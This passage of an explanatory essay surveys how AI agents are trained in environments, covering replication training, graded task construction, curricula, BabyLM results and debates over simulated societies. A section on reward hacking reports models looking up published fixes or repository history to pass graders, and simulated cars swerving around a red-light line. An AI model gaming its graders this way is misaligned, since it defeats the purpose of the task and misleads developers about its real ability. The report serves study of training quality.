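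They also estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person working nonstop would need about six years to solve them. This reinforcement learning stage used about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) of compute. A large pretraining run uses about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much. To match that while repeating each problem as often as before, reinforcement learning would need a thousand times as many problems, or about 6,000 years of human work. Barnett and colleagues round this to 10,000 years because nobody knows how often future models will repeat each task. They estimate that the video game *GTA V* took about as much human effort to make.

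Developers could hardly write that many tasks from scratch, so Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new program that behaves identically, which is graded against the original. Early tasks might involve small encryption tools, and later ones websites, professional software and games. A long replication task requires the model to follow instructions exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes and work carefully through a project that would take a person months.

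The proposal uses software the way pretraining uses text, as a huge stock of existing human work. But replication covers a much narrower range than text, because it trains only one activity, writing software to a given specification. A grader can also compare two programs only on the inputs it tries, so somebody still has to write thorough tests. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are difficult to write and that exact copying is a somewhat artificial task. They also doubt that replication training would be the last step to automating all work, because a model could become an excellent programmer without learning to manage a project or decide what to build.

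### What a training environment contains

For a language model, an environment consists of the actions the model can take and the *state* those actions change. In a coding environment, the model can run commands and edit files, and the state is a codebase as it stood just before somebody fixed a bug. A *task* adds an instruction, such as "fix this bug", and a *grader* that scores the result, here by running tests. Barber and Denain also describe a copy of the Airbnb website, where the model clicks and types to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates and the grader checks its answer. One copy of a website or office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

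When no simple program can judge the work, a second language model may grade it against a written list of criteria. This extends the method to more kinds of task, but the grades are less certain than a verifiable reward.

Developers can partly automate the production of coding tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a project, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 proposed changes to code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It kept changes that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each program, and the system ran the tests before and after the human programmer's fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards, and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5 per cent of the original changes. Another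 project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from the same code by inserting bugs into working programs and keeping those that make a test fail.

### Why reward hacking is the main quality problem

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to it as a top criterion of quality. A model asked to fix a bug may instead search online for the published solution, or look in the project's stored history for a later version in which a programmer has already fixed it. One founder said that securing a grader takes "many many iterations".

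Training compounds grading errors. If a model attempts a hard task eight times and succeeds only once, by cheating, training reinforces the cheating and discourages what the model did in the seven honest failures. The model then cheats more often on later tasks. A faster simulator gives it more chances to find the weak point in the grader.

Sisask and colleagues found an example in their simulated Tartu. Their software marked a red light with a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised any car that crossed it. Some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the end of the line. The researchers watched 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed 16 per cent to this trick. Most of the others happened because CARLA and their own simulator define running a red light differently. As far as they can tell, Gigaflow used much the same rule and had very few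 such violations, so the flaw in the rule may not fully explain the problem.

A grader can also be accurate but too crude. Many repairs may pass the same tests and get the same score, even though an experienced engineer would prefer some of them because they make the program easier to maintain.

Barber and Denain's interviewees had other requirements that make it harder to produce very many well-made tasks. If a model never succeeds at a task, developers need to know whether the task is hard or broken, so they may ask a second person to solve it without seeing the answer. Tasks should cover a smooth range of difficulty, and one researcher wanted them to draw on shared skills. Another complained about hastily made copies of websites that were too buggy to be useful. Several people said the main obstacle to producing more tasks was quality control, including checking that contractors hadn't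 asked a language model to do the work.

### RLVE's four hundred puzzles

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether more environments help. They built 400 environments by hand, each a type of puzzle that a program can generate in unlimited numbers and check automatically. The puzzles include sorting lists, Sudoku and finding routes through networks, and the model must solve them by reasoning, without running code.

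Many training environments use problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. In one, a program generates a mathematical function and computes its derivative, and the model must find a function with that derivative. The program checks the answer by differentiating it, so nobody needs to write software that can solve the problem.

Each environment also adjusts its difficulty to the model. For sorting, a higher level means a longer list. The model starts at level 0. Once it has made at least 128 attempts at its highest unlocked level, the next level unlocks if at least 90 per cent of them were right. Problems come from the four highest unlocked levels, so the easiest ones gradually drop out.

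Zeng and colleagues tested whether adaptive difficulty matters by comparing it with fixed ranges of levels, training a model with 7 billion weights on sorting and, separately, on multiplication. The model mastered everything in levels 0 to 1 and stopped learning, and it learned slowly on levels 0 to 100, where most problems were unsuitable. Adaptive difficulty did about as well as, or better than, a fixed range of 0 to 20, even though the test on the practised puzzle used almost exactly that range.

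They then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 training steps, the highest level the models had reached ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others, so no single setting would have suited every environment. A fixed range of 0 to 20 gave worse results for every model.

The main experiment varied the number of training environments. Zeng and colleagues randomly set aside 50 of the 400 environments and drew 50 problems from each to make a test of 2,500 problems, all of kinds the models had never practised. They trained the same four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining environments, with the same set-up each time. Each larger set contained the smaller ones. The single environment was multiplication, the set of four added division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 added puzzles about routes, logic and geometry.

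Every increase in the variety of training puzzles improved the models' scores on the 50 unfamiliar environments. Multiplication alone can supply unlimited problems, so the improvement must have come from the variety rather than from more data.

Finally, they used all 400 environments to train a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving after over 20,000 processor-hours of training on another dataset of about 136,000 problems. About 1,100 more processor-hours with the new environments raised its average score on six separate tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the old dataset for 3,600 processor-hours raised it by only 0.49 points. The old dataset was therefore at least partly responsible for the plateau.

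### Whether enough environments would give general ability

Zeng and colleagues' results are good evidence that adding environments helps with unfamiliar puzzles. They are much weaker evidence that enough environments would produce general ability.

Some of the unfamiliar puzzles were similar to the practised ones. The training set of 256 included a puzzle named CountdownEqual, and the test included one named CountdownClose. The test also asked for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, while one of the training puzzles asked how many such sets there are. Because all the puzzles came from one collection, a larger training set was more likely to contain a puzzle closely related to any given test puzzle. Scores would therefore rise with the number of training puzzles even if the models could only handle puzzles similar to those they had practised.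 Researchers could check this by withholding a whole family from training, such as every puzzle about networks, and seeing whether training on more puzzles of other kinds still improved scores on that family.

This objection applies less to the six separate tests, which did not come from the same collection. But they too consist of self-contained problems whose answers a program can check, and a gain of 3.37 points is modest. For evidence on a larger scale, Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so the improvements over 18 months came from later training, especially reinforcement learning. This shows how much such training can add, but not how far the skills spread beyond the kinds of work that OpenAI trained on. Kourabi and Patel themselves ask whether adding more environments is the path to general AI.

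Building enough varied environments is also difficult. If every fourfold increase in environments adds the same number of points, a developer with 256 environments would need over 16,000 to get three more such gains. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models build environments automatically, but found it hard to keep the quality up without human help. Projects like SWE-rebench produce tens of thousands of tasks, but all are software repairs. Adaptive difficulty doesn't solve this either, because it can make a list longer to sort but can't create a new kind of problem. Somebody still has to think of new kinds, and Leibo and colleagues hoped a society of agents would overcome the shortage of them.

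Tasks with automatic graders also don't represent human work as a whole. Zeng and colleagues leave creative writing and open-ended research to future work because no program can reliably score them. One founder told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics tasks, which are among the easiest to make and check, improves other abilities less. If that is generally true, which environments developers choose matters more than how many they use.

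Supporters can reply that a model doesn't need to transfer its skills very far if its training environments cover most of the work that people do, because almost any new task will then resemble something it has practised. Pretraining may have worked partly because it included text about nearly everything. Mechanize aims for this kind of coverage in proposing to simulate the full range of what people do at their jobs. The approach could automate a great deal of existing work even if the model remained poor at problems unlike any in its training.

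But full coverage would have to include working with others. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* compares training in the available environments to learning software engineering without internet access or the ability to collaborate with more than two people at once. Most of these environments do not support teams of agents. Developers who want realistic office tasks may therefore have to add simulated colleagues who reply, disagree and change their plans. The developers could still reset the office after each task.

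## The case for raising agents in stages

Developers who train a model on hundreds of kinds of task may adjust the difficulty of each as the model improves, as RLVE did, but the model still practises them all during the same period. Supporters of raising agents in stages think an agent should learn in an order closer to a child's, starting with simple experience of objects and its own movements, then language, then social life, because each stage supplies something the next one needs. An agent's *curriculum* is the order in which it meets its tasks, usually from easy to hard.

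### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how anyone could program a machine to pass for a person in written conversation. He guessed that the machine would need to store no more than about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write the program, if they discarded nothing. To save time, he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

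An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then build another and compare. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster, because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to fix it. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Electronic parts already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated that as a safety margin and didn't propose using it to shorten the machine's childhood.

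Turing thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of a machine's education. A teacher with no other way to communicate can convey roughly one piece of information per reward or punishment, so a pupil who had to learn a poem by guessing would be punished many times. The machine therefore also had to learn some language, so that the teacher could tell it things. The same limit applies to pass-or-fail rewards today, which carry at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. Language models get around this limit by learning from a great deal of text before they receive their first reward. But this is almost the reverse of a childhood, since they read encyclopaedias from the start and learn to act last.

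Turing didn't know whether to start with something abstract, such as chess, or to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought researchers should try both.

### Curiosity and social partners

The field of developmental robotics took up the second option, building robots that learn through their own bodies. A robot of this kind needs some way to decide what to practise when nobody has set it a task. Rewarding it for surprise seems natural, but then it might watch television static forever, because static never becomes predictable. A better rule rewards *learning progress*, the recent fall in the robot's prediction error:

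r(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

Here ē(t) is the average error in the robot's latest predictions about an activity, and ē(t − τ) is the same average a little earlier. Suppose the error for pushing a ball has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30. The robot then earns a reward of 0.20 for pushing the ball. It earns nothing for watching static, where the error stays at 0.90, or a blank wall, where it stays at 0.01. Once the ball has become predictable, its reward disappears and the robot moves on. Researchers call this kind of self-generated reward *intrinsic motivation*.

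Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner tried such a rule in 2007 on a robot dog, which they put on a baby's play mat with toys and a second robot that responded to its sounds. The dog began with disorganised movements, then concentrated on particular kinds of action, and later directed them at suitable objects. Nobody had programmed that sequence, although the dog had only a few kinds of action to discover. A separate teaching program can also use learning progress. *ADORA* (2026) summarises a method by Matiisen and colleagues in which a teacher algorithm chose the sub-tasks on which a student was improving fastest.

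Curiosity about objects doesn't explain how a child learns to argue or to plan in words. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that such abilities begin as exchanges with other people, which the child later learns to carry on alone. Researchers have tried to copy this process in "Vygotskian" agents. In IMAGINE, which Colas, Karch and others presented in 2020, a simulated partner describes what the agent has done. The agent adopts these descriptions as goals, and later recombines their words into new goals. For example, if it has heard about growing a plant and grasping a red cat, it might try to grow the cat. Other agents serve mainly as teachers in this approach, and they must already know the language.

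Vygotsky also described a *zone of proximal development*, the range of tasks that a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. Help therefore widens the range of tasks that are useful for training. For example, a trainer can let a model continue from the opening steps of a successful software repair.

### Compressing twenty years

A person needs about twenty years of experience to become a competent adult. Cannell, who proposed the simbox, expects general AI to need a similar amount, but thinks developers could gather it about a hundred times faster, in roughly ten weeks, by pooling the experience of parallel copies.

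A hundred copies of an agent can each drop a cup and learn that cups break. But after ten weeks, no copy has kept a friendship for ten years or lived with the results of a decision it made as a child. It's unclear how much of human development depends on such experiences.

Some researchers who expect advanced AI to work much like a brain are more optimistic about speed than Cannell, who doubts that a human-level agent could run much faster than real time. Computer chips operate about ten million times faster than neurons. By a very rough calculation, even software ten thousand times worse than the brain at dividing work among parallel parts would run a thousand times faster than a brain and gain twenty years of experience in about a week.

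Human carers would also slow the upbringing down. If it included 5,000 hours of live conversation, the conversation would take seven months without a break, compared with a week for everything else. Developers might instead let the agent learn by watching people on video, which they can play at any speed. But current systems are poor at working out how a world behaves by watching it. *BabyTheorist* (2026) tests this in a simple environment with eight levels, and every baseline system stalled within the first two. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 51 and 64 per cent on the first level, where the pass mark was 80. A learner that was given the environment's basic operations in advance cleared all eight levels in one of the simpler settings. This suggests that the main difficulty there was discovering the basic concepts, which a child would have to do in the earliest stage.

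Language is another obstacle. In an online exchange, a critic told Cannell that nobody knew how to make agents raised in a simulation learn a language from scratch, whereas language models start from what people have already written. Cannell replied that developers could surround the agent with adults who talk to it and to each other. He estimated that this would take ten or more years of data, which a thousand volunteers might supply in a couple of weeks each. Developers could reuse the simulated world for every design they tested, and would need only one more training run to give the successful design a modern education. His reply assumes a design that learns from conversation about as efficiently as a child does, which no one has yet built.

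### What a loving upbringing can't do

An affectionate upbringing could make an agent kind only if developers first built in something like human social instincts, and nobody yet understands those instincts well enough to copy them. Human children respond to kindness because evolution gave them the drives to do so. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results. If a program's only goal is to produce paperclips, loving parents will not change that goal.

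Cannell's design partly allows for this, since it includes a mechanism that connects what an agent learns about others' wishes to its own goals. Experience would still matter a great deal, as it does for children who grow up in neglectful orphanages. But even an agent with carefully copied instincts would differ from a child in its body, its speed and probably its memory, so developers couldn't safely predict its adult character from what they know about people.

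### Starting small

Raising an agent in stages might help it reach a given level of ability sooner, which would save developers time and compute. It might also produce abilities that the agent would never get from the same material in random order. The stages would be necessary only if they had this second effect. To distinguish the two effects, researchers would need to give two learners the same material in different orders and keep training until neither improved.

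Elman made the classic case for training in stages in 1993. He trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language, some with nested clauses. The network failed when it was trained on the whole language from the start. It succeeded when simple sentences came first, and also when Elman limited its memory at first and gradually extended it. He suggested that a young child's limited memory might be an advantage, because it filters out complicated sentences until the child has learned the simple patterns.

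In 1999, Rohde and Plaut found the opposite with similar networks. Their networks learned the complex language from the start, and training them on simple sentences first tended to make them learn it less well, especially when the language had realistic restrictions on which words go together. They thought Elman's network might have failed because its initial weights were too small for it to learn well. If so, starting small had compensated for poorly chosen weights.

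Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur ran a much larger comparison on image recognition in *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021). With ordinary data and enough training time, easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orders did about equally well. Easy-to-hard order helped when training time was short or many of the labels were wrong. These results fit much better with the claim that ordering saves time than with the claim that it creates new abilities.

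### Learning from a child's share of words

Children learn to talk from fewer than 100 million words, while language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). BabyLM is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to narrow that gap. Entrants in its main tracks train a model on 10 million or 100 million words, and since 2025 the model may go through them at most ten times. Many of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and the model must assign a higher probability to the correct one.

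The first round showed that a model can learn robust grammar from a human-sized amount of text, though Wilcox et al. (2025) say that it didn't do so in a cognitively plausible way. Entrants have also tried putting the text in a childlike order, sorting it by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, but *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) concludes that none of this brought consistent gains. The content didn't have to be childlike either, as one of the 2025 winners had trained on no speech addressed to children.

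Curriculum learning was nevertheless the most popular approach in 2025. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the best entries instead changed the model's architecture or training objective. That round also allowed a small student model to learn from a larger teacher, which is the closest the competition has come to Vygotsky's idea. In the organisers' own examples, a small GPT-2 model averaged 36.2 points across all the tests after training on text alone, and 37.3 when a teacher corrected its writing. A model with a better architecture reached 43.5 without a teacher. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), neither dialogue nor child-inspired reinforcement learning was enough to make a small model communicate well.

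Ordering training text by measurements of the model has worked better than ordering it by ideas about how children learn. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports that sorting text by its estimated influence on the model's training beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points for one type of model and 4.62 for another. The researchers suspect that the gain comes from the mechanics of training and has little to do with any resemblance to childhood.

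*Language Exposure Matters* (Hwang, Edman and Fraser, 2026) compared two ways of training small models on English, Dutch and Chinese. Some models saw all three languages throughout, while others saw the same total amount of text but began with one language and then moved to an even mixture. The models that saw all three throughout did better in all 15 comparisons. When 80 per cent of the text was English, the staged model scored 3.29 points lower on average, with most of the loss in Dutch and Chinese. Each result comes from a single run, and the stages separated languages rather than levels of difficulty, so the experiment mainly shows the danger of specialising too early.

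Other 2026 entries did benefit from changes during training. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that treating each line of text as a separate unit at first, then training on whole documents, raised its model's score on one grammar test by 8.5 points and slightly lowered it on another. In *When the Weakest Language Keeps Moving* (2026), a model whose mix of languages changed during training scored 0.381, compared with 0.359 for a model of the same size with a fixed mix.

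Two studies of pretraining outside the competition help to separate a curriculum's effect on learning speed from its effect on ability. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of learning phases, but the order changed how long they spent in each phase and what text they saw there. Among smaller models, training was also less stable with random order, though the gap narrowed as the models got larger. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes taking the text a model had seen up to its best point under a curriculum, shuffling it, and training again. The shuffled text worked better than a random selection, but the original order worked better still. This suggests that the order itself had some effect, though the comparison favours the curriculum by stopping at the point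 where the curriculum did best.

All of these models learned from text alone, without the physical experience that is supposed to come first in a staged upbringing. This year, NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* is launching a competition that will extend the idea to models that also learn from images.

### Letting a teacher algorithm choose

Developers can train a second program to propose levels instead of fixing their order in advance. If this program is rewarded whenever the learner fails, it will build levels that nobody can solve. PAIRED, a method that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead rewards it for *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the learner's score. Since the best possible score is usually unknown, PAIRED estimates it by training another agent on the same levels. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

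| Level | Other agent's score | Learner's score | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Maze with one way through | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sealed room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The teacher gets the most reward for the maze, because it is solvable but the learner hasn't mastered it. When the learner's score on it rises to 0.85, the regret falls to 0.05, and the teacher has to find something harder. In the original experiments, agents trained this way did better on unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes.

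A teacher that has to learn from scratch can be slow, so later methods simplified its job. Prioritised Level Replay generates levels at random and returns to those with high estimated regret, and ACCEL makes small changes to such levels, much as POET did with its obstacle courses. But in *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford and colleagues found that common regret estimates tracked the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so agents spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered. They got better results in several environments by choosing levels with a high *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. This score measures the strength of the training signal from pass-or-fail attempts.

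Results like these are good evidence for choosing levels carefully, but weaker evidence about the effect of order, because the competing methods also differ in which levels they train on. Researchers could isolate the effect of order by recording all the levels a teacher proposed and giving them to a new agent in shuffled order, as *Beyond Random Sampling* did with text.

### Easy-to-hard training in reinforcement learning

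Language models that practise reasoning give a clearer test, because researchers can generate problems at any level of difficulty. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks. They divided the puzzles into four levels of difficulty and compared several training schedules.

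| Training schedule | Hard puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|
| Hard puzzles only | 0% |
| All levels except the easiest, mixed | 0% |
| All four levels, mixed evenly | 21.1% or 26.3% |
| One level after another | 5.8% |
| Gradual shift from easy to hard, four schedules | 32.9%, 10.5%, 2.0% and 0% |

The easiest puzzles made the biggest difference. Without them, the model presumably almost never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. Once they were in the mixture, the order of the puzzles mattered less consistently. Parashar and colleagues give two figures for the even mixture, which suggests that differences of about five points may be noise. Three of their four gradual schedules did worse than either figure. The best one moved on quickly from the easiest puzzles but kept sampling from a wide range, so it was similar to a mixture weighted towards hard problems. On an arithmetic puzzle,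 though, strict stages scored 31.5 per cent on hard problems, compared with 18.1 per cent for the even mixture.

They also prove that a curriculum can need fewer samples than training directly on the hard task, under certain conditions. In their example there are three stages, and each stage needs 1.96 times as many samples as the one before. If the last stage costs 1 unit, the whole curriculum costs

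1 + 1/1.96 + 1/1.96² ≈ 1.77 units.

The paper assumes that direct training would require 1.8 units, which puts the curriculum ahead by less than 2 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on how much harder direct training is, which the theorem takes as given. The result is also about speed, since it compares how much training each method needs to reach the same accuracy.

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six models with up to 9 billion weights on short arithmetic and logic problems, then tested them on longer ones. They compared training in random order with several alternatives, including easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy. No order had a consistent advantage. For example, one small model solved 3 per cent of arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps before training, 27 per cent after training in random order and 28 per cent after training from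 easy to hard. The researchers note that order might still affect how quickly models learn, which their comparison of final scores would miss.

Strict stages can also make training less effective. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, gave a very small model 220,000 practice tasks, such as working out who ends up with an object after a series of exchanges. Mixing all levels evenly worked better than three easy-to-hard stages, and three stages worked better than six. The staged models got better at the harder problems but worse at others. Each new stage can overwrite what the model learned in the previous one, and some of the training goes into adjusting to the change.

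The main contrary result comes from *Ladders of Thought* (2026), where easy-to-hard training reached a higher final accuracy than random order, and hard-to-easy did worst. Random order gave reasonably fast progress at first but then plateaued. This is some of the better evidence that order can affect a model's final accuracy as well as how fast it learns. A schedule that adapted to the model did better than any fixed one.

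The evidence that ordering can save training time is much stronger than the evidence that it creates abilities that random order can't. But these experiments mostly order problems of one kind, whereas supporters of a staged upbringing argue that physical experience prepares an agent for language, and language for social life. Experience in a simulated world is also hard to shuffle. An agent that can't yet open a door can't meet the people behind it, so some of the order comes from the agent's own abilities. Researchers could test whether the early stages are necessary by placing a second agent directly among those people, giving it the same total experience, and seeing whether it catches up.

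## The case that no simulated society is needed

Language models have become the most capable general AI systems without the physical and social experience that children have before they learn to read. Sceptics about simulated societies start from that fact and make four arguments: human text already records what a society would teach, a shortage of environments did not hold back AI, learning from existing data may be far from its limit, and agents that do need experience can get it from real use.

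### Text as the record of a society

Human societies spent thousands of years competing, cooperating and correcting each other's mistakes, and people wrote down much of what they learned. A standard sales contract, for example, contains solutions to problems of trust that earlier traders learned about by being cheated. A model can learn these solutions by learning to predict such contracts, without going through the traders' experience. A simulated society would have to repeat the whole process to produce knowledge that developers can already download as text.

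Reasoning helps a model predict text. For example, a model that can follow a proof will predict its last line better than one that can't. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

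This argument is strongest against proposals that start without text, such as Cannell's simbox. It is weaker against a society of language models, whose members would start from existing text and try to add to it.

Text is also an incomplete record. People write down their results more often than their failed attempts, and they leave out much of what skilled workers do by habit. Text cannot contain a discovery that nobody has made, which was the point of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' double-slit example. But a model can combine what it has read into something new. OpenAI says one of its models has begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mathematics is a favourable case because a proof requires no new observation of nature.

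### Whether environments were the bottleneck

In 2020, Ngo argued that the right training environments might be rare and deserved more attention. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that a lack of environments wasn't what was holding back progress. Gwern argued that work on Go had never been held back by the lack of a simulator, and that agents that struggled with the hard games in the commonly used set of 57 Atari games would not have done better with hundreds more games. OpenAI's Universe had given agents a huge range of games and websites to practise on, and it had still failed. GPT-3's training had not covered all of its text even once. Gwern doubted that developers would ever have so much compute that their main problem was inventing tasks hard enough to use it on.

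Ngo answered that progress on existing environments was not very useful evidence. He wanted to know whether different environments would bring researchers much closer to general AI. He imagined giving researchers algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much compute. If they still wouldn't know what to train on, environments would become a bottleneck unless somebody worked on them in the meantime. He conceded that this claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades.

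An industry has since emerged to build and sell environments, which mostly supports Ngo's forecast. Strong models use up tasks quickly, so the situation Gwern found hard to imagine has partly arrived, sooner than Ngo's "coming decades" suggested.

But the laboratories are buying graded tasks for models that have already learned a great deal from text, whereas Ngo's original argument was about worlds in which general intelligence might arise from nothing. Gwern can still claim, more narrowly, that pretraining supplied broad ability first, without any special environment. The purchases also show only that one more environment is worth its price to a developer, not that environments are the main limit on progress.

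There is some evidence that the choice of training environments matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a speed-up around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and let models reason at length. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI's researchers suggest that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If that is why WeirdML V2 was an exception, models improve mainly at the kinds of work they practise, and choosing the wrong environments would be a serious mistake. But this is only one possible explanation, and several changes in training happened at once.

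### How far learning from data can go

Supporters of agent societies expect models to absorb human writing faster than people can produce more. Until recently, outsiders had little direct evidence about this because developers rarely published their *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on.

To calculate it, a program shows the model "I really like", for instance, and records the probability the model gives to the actual next word, "chocolate". It does this for every token (a word or piece of a word), takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

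L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to token tᵢ given the tokens before it. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure, also called log-perplexity, for its models since GPT-3.5, using code from its own codebase as the test text. The losses below are as reported by overfeed.news, and the right-hand column converts each to the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) of the correct next token.

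| Model or range | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, so OpenAI's models are not the only ones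 still improving at prediction.

The slow years are not good evidence that data was running out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the company kept building on GPT-4o, as Kourabi and Patel report, the loss stayed flat largely because OpenAI was not deploying a better pretrained model.

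The recent acceleration may have an equally ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks any other explanation has to improve on this one. If gw is right, the sevenfold increase is partly due to OpenAI catching up, and the rate could drop again.

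These figures therefore show that OpenAI's pretraining had not reached a plateau by late 2026, but not how much useful data is left. The published chart plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against compute as well. Loss can fall because the model is larger, the training algorithm is better, or developers found new text or had other models write some. If other models wrote some of the text, the falling loss might depend partly on simulated practice, since laboratories already turn successful attempts at tasks into training examples.

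The measurement is also limited to code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the company did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Even a perfect measurement on code would be little evidence of how much models can still learn from, say, medical records or letters.

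Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, provide more informative evidence about data because they varied it directly, though at a tiny scale. They took the best-documented public training method and text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data gave the same improvement as 12 times more compute, while six years of better methods gave the same improvement as 3.7 times more. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later collections drew on the whole internet and used trained filters to select the most useful pages.

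Developers can evidently get much more from human text by collecting and selecting it better. But the largest of these training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one sixty-millionth of a large pretraining run, and Patel and Han think careful selection may matter less for big models, which have room for low-quality text. They also warn that selection can't improve a fixed stock of text indefinitely, so pretraining progress will stall if text written by models proves a poor substitute. They did not test whether it is a poor substitute and have no particular reason to expect that it is.

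Pretraining may continue to improve, but it does not account for all recent gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with public weights, those with the same loss improve about half as fast as the best ones overall (the uncertainty range is 35 to 75 per cent). Text alone has therefore not been enough, but what developers added was mostly a single model practising graded tasks, which does not require a society of agents.

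### Learning from real use

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, agree with supporters of agent societies that human data is too limited. But in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they propose that agents learn mainly from their own experience of the world. They place simulation in an earlier era of the field, when agents mastered closed problems with exact rewards but could not progress to open-ended ones.

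They imagine agents that learn over months or years and receive rewards based on the measured consequences of their actions. A health assistant, for example, could track a user's sleep and activity through a wearable device and learn which advice works. The user would choose the goal, and the system would learn which measurements to reward. Such an agent could discover things that no human adviser had written down, and it would face no sim-to-real gap because it would train in the same setting where it works.

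Sceptics of simulation can also accept that agents benefit from interacting with other minds, because an assistant with millions of users already talks to a greater variety of people than any programmer could simulate.

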